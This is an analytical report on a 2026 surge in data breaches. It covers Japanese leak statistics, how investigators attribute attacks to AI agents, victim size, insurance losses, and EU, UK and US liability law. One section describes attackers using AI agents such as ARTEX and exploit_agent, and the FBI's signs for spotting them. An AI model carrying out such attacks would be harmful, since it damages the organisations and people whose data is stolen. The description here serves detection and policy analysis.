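Japan has published the most detailed numbers. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com. The commission's summary of leaks through unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), records between 163 and 185 reports a month from April to June, 303 in September, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Reports had already risen by the spring, when they averaged 171 a month, more than 60% above the monthly average for the previous fiscal year, which had 1,256 reports in total.

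The commission sorts the reports by the number of people whose data may have leaked. Comparing daily rates shows which sizes grew fastest:

| People affected | Reports, April to June | Reports, 1 to 16 October | Growth in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | 462 | 588 | 7 times |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 14 | 23 | 9 times |
| More than 1 million | 7 | 22 | 18 times |
| Not yet known | 31 | 197 | 36 times |
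| All | 514 | 830 | 9 times |

Most reports concern smaller leaks, but the frequency of the largest leaks grew more than twice as fast as that of small ones. The comparison includes only seven large leaks from the spring, six of them in April. The result would hold even if every leak of unknown size were small, because the daily rate of small leaks would then have grown only about ninefold.

These categories describe the data a company held, which is a poor guide to its size. A five-person online shop may hold records on 200,000 customers, while a large steel company may hold few beyond those of its staff. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) lists Sony Life Insurance, the game publisher Bandai Namco, the airline All Nippon Airways, and Kyushu University and its hospital among the organisations that reported possible leaks in late October.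 Newspapers name large companies more readily than small ones, so this list does not show who was hit most often.

The harm to individuals is concentrated in a few large leaks. About 260 million records leaked between April and mid-October, counting people once for each leak that affected them. Of the 2,094 reports, 41 (2%) were of leaks that each affected more than a million people. Those 41 account for at least 95 million of the records, and probably many more.

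The number of reports overstates the number of attacks. When an attacker breaks into a contractor that handles a company's data, both the contractor and the company may report it, as the commission notes. On 13 November an attack on Karte, a service for distributing information to customers, led to leaks at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between 1 April and 16 October.

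Other counts also rose, but by less. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026) reports 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, up 138% from September, while the commission's daily rate grew fivefold between the same months. Haberler's count might be closer to the number of separate attacks, if it counts an attack on a supplier only once, or it might miss attacks that companies never announced.

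More reporting could account for some of the increase. News of one breach leads other companies to check their own systems, and some of what they find will be months old. The commission's figures go by the date of the report, so a July intrusion discovered and reported in October counts towards October. This is a weaker explanation for the largest leaks, since criminals often advertise stolen data on millions of people and many of those thefts would have come to light anyway. But the figures also miss some breaches, because they exclude government bodies, and financial and telecoms companies report to other authorities.

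Japan's breaches rose between spring and October, probably severalfold. The commission's table does not mention AI, though, and *Double Trouble* says only that attackers are thought to have used it in many of the breaches.

### How anyone knows that AI was involved

The most direct evidence comes from companies that run AI models, because they can see what their customers ask for. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber misuse, roughly 65 a month. But this count excludes attackers who run open models themselves, which the NCSC considers one of the main sources of cheap attacks. The count also depends on how hard Anthropic looks for misuse, and it ends before the autumn.

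Attackers sometimes expose their own tools. Google, for example, found exploit_agent on an unprotected server, and the discovery left little doubt about how the operator worked. Because such finds depend on attackers' mistakes, they can prove that a method exists but not how common it is.

In most cases, investigators have only the traces on the victim's systems. The FBI lists several signs of an AI agent, including very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of any password it discovers. ARTEX may also leave its name in the records of a visit or in file names. The FBI warns that attackers can remove or fake these names, and ordinary scanning programs are fast too.

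Such errors can greatly change the reported number of AI attacks. Suppose, for example, that AI agents carried out 200 of 1,000 attacks, and that investigators recognised 80% of these but wrongly attributed 10% of the other attacks to AI. They would report 240 AI attacks, a third of them wrongly. If attackers then disguised their tools so that investigators recognised only 30%, the reported number would drop to 140, more than half of them wrongly labelled, even though AI agents still carried out 200 attacks. The reported number can also rise when an agency publishes a list of signs, as the FBI did on 13 November, and more people start checking for them.

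Even a correct label may prove little about the harm. An attacker who would have broken in with an ordinary scanner may now do so with ARTEX, which raises the number of AI-assisted attacks but not the number of victims. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), based on its casework and on data from more than 625,000 customers, found that AI mostly helped attackers move faster through familiar operations. Speed still hurts victims who would otherwise have noticed an intruder in time, and it lets the same people attack more organisations. CISA says the second effect has happened.

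Public alarm can lead people to count incidents that were not attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that widespread outages disrupted Microsoft services and several US federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning, and that officials attributed most of them to technical faults. The Agriculture Department, however, reported a cybersecurity incident.

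The warnings from Britain and the US connect attacks to AI but include no figures, and Japan's figures have no firm connection to AI. The timing matches, and so do the methods, since all these sources describe attacks on online services. The most plausible reading is that attacks really did rise and that AI tools helped cause the rise, though how much they contributed is unknown.

### Who the victims were

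Government bodies are the most visible victims, partly because of which incidents CISA and the NCSC see. CISA's job is to protect federal agencies, which call it when something goes wrong, and the NCSC deals with the incidents that matter most to the country. A dentist or a small haulage firm is unlikely to call either of them, so the prominence of government in these warnings is weak evidence that attackers prefer government targets.

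Breaches through shared suppliers are better documented. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* reports that the survey company MM Research Institute counted 237 data breaches in Japan in November. Of these, 52 were at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses, such as sending marketing emails or analysing customer data, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. The FBI also singles out partner and supplier systems as places to secure. As with MOVEit, a client of such a service can install every update and still lose its customers' data.

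Large companies may be prominent among the victims because automated attackers search more thoroughly, even though cheaper attacks should mainly add small victims. Suppose that a large company has 500 internet-facing applications, each with a 1% chance of a serious forgotten weakness. A person with time to check 20 of them has an 18% chance of finding one, while an AI agent that checks all 500 has a more than 99% chance. For a small firm with three applications, the same thorough search has only a 3% chance of success. The NCSC describes this kind of exhaustive search as one of the main advantages of the new tools.

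A large organisation can thus be worse off than a small one even if small firms make up most of the new victims. The small firm in the example may never have faced a serious search before, and its 3% chance of a break-in is new. If there were 100 times as many small firms as large ones, and attackers searched every small firm, small firms would account for about three-quarters of the successful attacks.

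The autumn data cannot be used to test this, because no published figures sort victims by number of employees. The 588 smaller leaks that Japan recorded in early October could have come from hundreds of small firms, or mostly from large ones that each lost a few thousand records. Firms that keep no logs would not know they had anything to report. Households are missing altogether, because a hacked camera or router normally triggers no report to a privacy regulator. A hacked website that holds no personal data normally triggers none either.

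## Who pays in the end, and can the law move the cost?

Insurers' records from before the autumn attacks can be used to group victims by size. The largest collection, in Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), covers about 70,000 US insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Among claims with a recorded loss, the loss exceeded $83,000 in half, $920,000 in one in ten and $5 million in one in 40.

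### Losses by size

| Annual revenue | Median loss | Loss as a share of revenue in the worst 2.5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25 million | $38,000 | Over 7% |
| $25 million to $250 million | $96,000 | No more than 2% |
| Over $250 million | $283,000 | No more than 2% |

Large companies lose far more money per incident. Their worst 2.5% of claims start at about $22 million, compared with about $1 million for the smallest group of firms. But small firms lose more relative to what they earn. A shop with revenue of $2 million and a profit margin of 5% earns $100,000 a year, so losing 7% of revenue, or $140,000, would cost it more than a year's profit. A company with revenue of $1 billion and the same margin would lose $20 million, or two-fifths of its annual profit, if it lost 2% of revenue.

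Verizon calls its figures a floor because they leave out uninsured losses and damage to reputation. But they also leave out 45% of claims, mostly incidents that cost less than the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Among the smallest firms, only 22% of claims fell into this group. The typical incident at a large company may therefore cost less than the table suggests.

The Geneva Association (2026), a think tank for insurers, puts the median yearly loss from a breach at nearly $3 million, more than 30 times Verizon's median claim. The most likely reason is that small incidents seldom become public, so known breaches are mostly serious ones.

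In the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2025), 81% of small US businesses said they had suffered a breach in the past year, and 62.5% of those put the cost above $250,000. The US has 5.58 million firms with 1 to 499 employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Provides Resources, Data Tools, Website for Small Businesses* (2026). If the survey's results held for all of them, breaches would cost them more than $700 billion a year, or about 2.5% of the US economy. That is hard to believe, and firms that had suffered a bad breach were probably more willing to answer the survey.

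Insurers disagree about whether small firms' losses are growing. Figures from the insurer Chubb, reported in Insurance Journal, show that the average claim from US companies with revenue of $1 billion or more doubled to about $4.4 million in 2025, while small firms' claims stayed stable. At-Bay (2026), another insurer, found the steepest rise, 26%, among its customers with revenue under $25 million. It blames gangs that pick one vulnerable product and attack everyone who runs it. The two companies insure different customers, so both could be right. Verizon's claims data ends in October 2025 and Chubb's in December, so neither set can show whether cheap AI attacks have since shifted losses towards small firms.

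### Is 96% a lot?

Larger firms are at least 13 times as likely as small ones to appear among the ransomware victims whose size Verizon (2026) knows. Small firms make up about 96% of those victims, and Verizon concludes that ransomware affects them disproportionately, but they make up an even larger share of all firms. Verizon counts any organisation with fewer than 1,000 employees as small. Firms with fewer than 500 already represented 99.7% of US workplaces with paid staff in 2023, according to America's SBDC, a network of advice centres for small businesses. Larger firms are therefore at most 0.3% of the total but about 4% of the victims.

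The comparison is rough, because Verizon's victims come from many countries and the 99.7% figure covers only the US. Insurance data also suggest that attackers succeed more often against big firms than small ones. At the insurer Coalition, 5.72% of customers with revenue above $100 million made a claim, compared with 1.21% of those with revenue under $25 million (Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*).

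Small firms look worse off if we count workers instead of companies. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business 2026* (2026) reports that firms with fewer than 500 employees have 45.9% of private-sector workers. Since small firms make up 96% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's count, they suffer about 28 times as many attacks per worker as larger firms. The ratio would be somewhat lower if the worker share also included firms with 500 to 999 employees, as Verizon's count does.

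Carrier Management (2025) reports on 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024. Small and medium-sized firms made 98% of them, but the 2% from large companies accounted for over half of all costs. The average claim from a large company therefore cost at least 49 times as much as the average claim from a smaller firm. A small firm is still more likely than a large one to lose a year's profit.

### From the victim to everyone else

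A company with a suitable policy can pass most of its direct costs to its insurer. The broker Willis studied 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss and 90% of the average loss to the company's own business, according to Insurance Journal. Willis makes its money arranging insurance, and its figures don't include uninsured firms.

Insurers recover the money through premiums. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) names the number of claims per policy and the average cost of a claim as the main reasons prices change. Careful customers pay part of the cost of other customers' break-ins, although insurers can charge less to firms that protect themselves. Since November 2025, a free scheme called Control Assist has matched 56 basic security measures to the questions insurers ask. This may help a small firm see which measures would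 make it easier to insure.

Insurance works badly when one flaw hits everyone at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $50,000 in a year. The expected total is $5 million, and if the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $6.5 million. If all 10,000 firms run the same program and a single attack hits them together one year in a hundred, the expected total is still $5 million, but the insurer owes $500 million in the year of the attack. Anderson and Moore note that insurers respond to such risks by charging more, which leaves firms with too little insurance. In Verizon's claims data, attacks and faults that spread through shared software are only 2% of cases, but they are the most likely to reach a policy's limit, and the largest exceed $100 million.

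The Identity Theft Resource Center reports that small businesses also pass the cost of cybercrime on to consumers. Business partners can lose income without being breached themselves, as about 5,000 organisations did when an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025. Such links are common, with an outside supplier or partner playing a part in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), up 60% on the year before.

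People rarely recover much money when their data leaks. Only 6.4% of the claims in Verizon's insurance study include any payment for liability to outsiders, such as lawsuits and fines, and the median payment is about $22,000. Split among 5,000 people whose records a firm lost, that would be $4.40 each before legal fees. The 6.4% share will probably rise, because lawsuits take years and Verizon expects some newer claims to grow. Healthcare is an exception. Liability makes up 23% of its known losses, perhaps because health records are sensitive and US law protects them more strictly.

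These figures hardly include the harm to patients and pupils. "Business interruption" in an insurance claim covers the income a hospital loses while its systems are down, but not a patient's postponed scan or a pupil's missed lessons. Taxpayers bear some of the remaining cost. In a survey by Sophos, 72% of state and local government bodies paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector.

When criminals attack a bank or website through a captured router, the victim may file its own claim, but neither the router's owner nor its maker pays any of it.

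### Why the people who could prevent it don't

Anderson and Moore use an example from banking to show what can happen when the people who guard a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card payment, while British banks could often insist that their cash machines were secure and the customer was mistaken. Although British banks were liable less often, they spent more on security and suffered more fraud, because staff who knew that nobody would take complaints seriously became careless. This is only one comparison, and the two countries' banks differed in other ways, but it supports the old legal rule that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

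Software makers can often manage the risk best, but the market gives them little reason to. Anderson and Moore borrow George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and soon only bad cars are for sale, at about $1,000. Software buyers can't judge security either, and sometimes the makers can't. A maker who spends an extra year on testing can't charge more for it, and loses customers to rivals who release earlier.

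AI scanning could weaken this argument a little. If buyers could have an AI system check a program before paying for it, they could tell how careful its maker had been. But buyers of routers and cameras rarely get to see the code, and few would know how to judge the results.

Device makers have even less reason to spend. In the invented router attack, owners lost $160,000 and strangers lost $3.2 million. Suppose the maker could have prevented all of it for $500,000. Even if every owner sued and won, the maker would pay them less than prevention would have cost. It would choose prevention only if the strangers could claim as well, or if it faced a fine of more than $500,000.

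Owners' spending on security would also mostly protect strangers. Making the manufacturer pay for all the harm would not solve this, because an owner who expects compensation has less reason to install an update.

### What Europe now requires

The European Union is trying both methods. One law sets duties for makers and fines those who neglect them, regardless of who was harmed. The other lets injured people claim compensation.

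| Law | What it requires | Start | Products sold earlier | Free open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Report attacks on a product's flaws, then sell secure products and fix their flaws | Reporting: 11 September 2026. The rest: 11 December 2027 | Reporting only, unless someone substantially modifies them after December 2027 | Exempt if non-commercial; lighter duties for foundations that support it |
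| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensate people for certain harm from defects, including defects in software | 9 December 2026 | The 1985 directive still applies | Exempt if non-commercial, but a company that builds it into a product is liable |
| UK connected-product rules | No shared default passwords, a contact for reporting flaws, and a published end date for updates | 29 April 2024 | Not covered | Not covered as such, since the rules apply to devices |

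Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that learns of attackers using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also tell affected users. National teams can delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, which matters because a list of unfixed flaws under attack would be valuable to criminals.

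AI tools are finding thousands of flaws, but makers don't have to report even a serious one unless they have reliable evidence that somebody has used it in an attack.

Makers must report attacks even on products they no longer support, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If criminals attack the older of the two invented routers, its maker must warn the authorities and its customers, but it doesn't have to write a fix. The law also doesn't require makers to search for problems in products they sold years ago, so a maker that ignores its old routers will have less to report. However, a customer's complaint is enough to start the countdown to the reporting deadline. The European Commission's guidance on these points, published on 27 July, is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities to follow it.

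From December 2027 makers must also fix flaws, free of charge, for a support period of at least five years, or less if buyers will use the product for a shorter time. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes this duty as lasting for a product's "full operational lifecycle", but Addleshaw Goddard says, more precisely, that it ends with the support period. In the earlier example of a router that loses support five years after launch, the average buyer went without updates for 56% of its eight-year life. If each buyer got five years from the date of purchase, the share would fall to 38%. This improvement would come slowly. If households replace an eighth of their routers each year, half of the routers in use at the end of 2031 will still date from before the rule.

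The Act may help volunteers as well as burden them. A company that finds a flaw in a free component it uses must report it to the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Overstretched projects would get more reports, but some would come with fixes. Foundations and other bodies that support open-source projects have a few duties, which according to TechTarget include reporting, but they can't be fined.

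Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which Addleshaw Goddard thinks may matter more to makers.

The Product Liability Directive lets individuals claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss of personal data files. A maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold if the harm came from its failure to supply security updates. It is usually not liable if it supplied the update and the owner never installed it. A criminal's part in the attack does not reduce what the maker owes.

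Many of the losses in this report fall outside the directive. A family whose photographs ransomware has destroyed could claim from the maker of a defective program. The bakery that lost a week of online orders and the bank that refunded a stranger could not, because the directive excludes businesses and purely financial losses. A leak of someone's records is not enough for a claim either, although EU data protection law lets that person seek compensation from the organisation that held them. The directive will therefore move some household losses to software makers and leave most spillover losses with those who bear them now. It also takes effect only through national laws, so people in a country that misses the deadline for passing them may have to wait.

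### Britain and the United States

Britain's rules require less of makers. They ban the shared factory passwords that let Mirai spread, and they require a maker to publish how long it will supply security updates. But the maker can choose any period, and owners have no right to a fix after it ends. The rules mainly help buyers compare products, which addresses Akerlof's problem more than the harm to strangers. A company that breaks them can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

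The United States has no general federal law that makes software companies pay for harm from insecure products. Most licences disclaim such liability, and courts have tended to uphold these disclaimers when the loss is only financial. The Biden administration proposed changing this in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, but Congress did not pass such a law. Narrower rules cover some devices. Since 2023, makers of new medical devices that connect to the internet have had to show regulators how they will deal with flaws after sale. California has required reasonable security in connected devices since 2020, but only public officials can enforce the rule, so a household cannot use it to sue the maker of its camera.

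American consumers may still gain from the European rules, because a company that sells one router worldwide has little reason to write a fix and give it only to Europeans.

### Small makers, dead makers and makers abroad

Compliance has a fixed cost, which is highest per user for products with few users. If paperwork, testing and a person on call for the 24-hour deadline cost a developer €20,000 a year, that is €2 per user for a program with 10,000 users and €100 per user for one with 200. Some developers of small products will stop selling them. Installed copies will keep running without fixes, so their users could end up less safe than before. A developer could also avoid the duties altogether by giving the program away without any business behind it.

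The EU has tried to limit this. Micro and small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, and the Commission's guidance includes 67 examples showing who is covered and how, according to TechInformed. It is too early to know how many makers will leave, because the full duties don't start for another year.

Liability could burden small makers more than the paperwork does. A developer working alone may have a plugin on a million websites, and one flaw could harm them all in the same week. Anderson and Moore doubted that even Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it responsible for all its customers' losses, because a single flaw in a shared program can harm many customers at once. The EU's directive avoids the worst of this problem by excluding business losses, but as a result it shifts little of the cost to software makers.

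EU law only partly reaches manufacturers outside the EU. An injured person can claim from the importer instead, and in some cases from the company that stores and ships the goods. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells a device under its own brand takes on the manufacturer's duties, even if another company built it. These rules should cover a shop chain that puts its name on a cheap Chinese camera. They help much less when a buyer orders a television box from an overseas seller who disappears a month later, or when a factory installs malware on purpose, since it is unlikely to report it.

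No law can make a bankrupt company write an update. The directive allows EU countries to set up compensation funds for people harmed by products whose makers no longer exist, but doesn't require them to, and a fund pays for harm but doesn't prevent it. A government could instead pay to replace the old devices. In the invented example, attackers captured 10,000 of the 100,000 older routers, and each captured router cost its owner $10 and strangers $200, or $2.1 million in all. Replacing all 100,000 at $50 each would cost $5 million, which would be worth spending to prevent three such attacks but not one.
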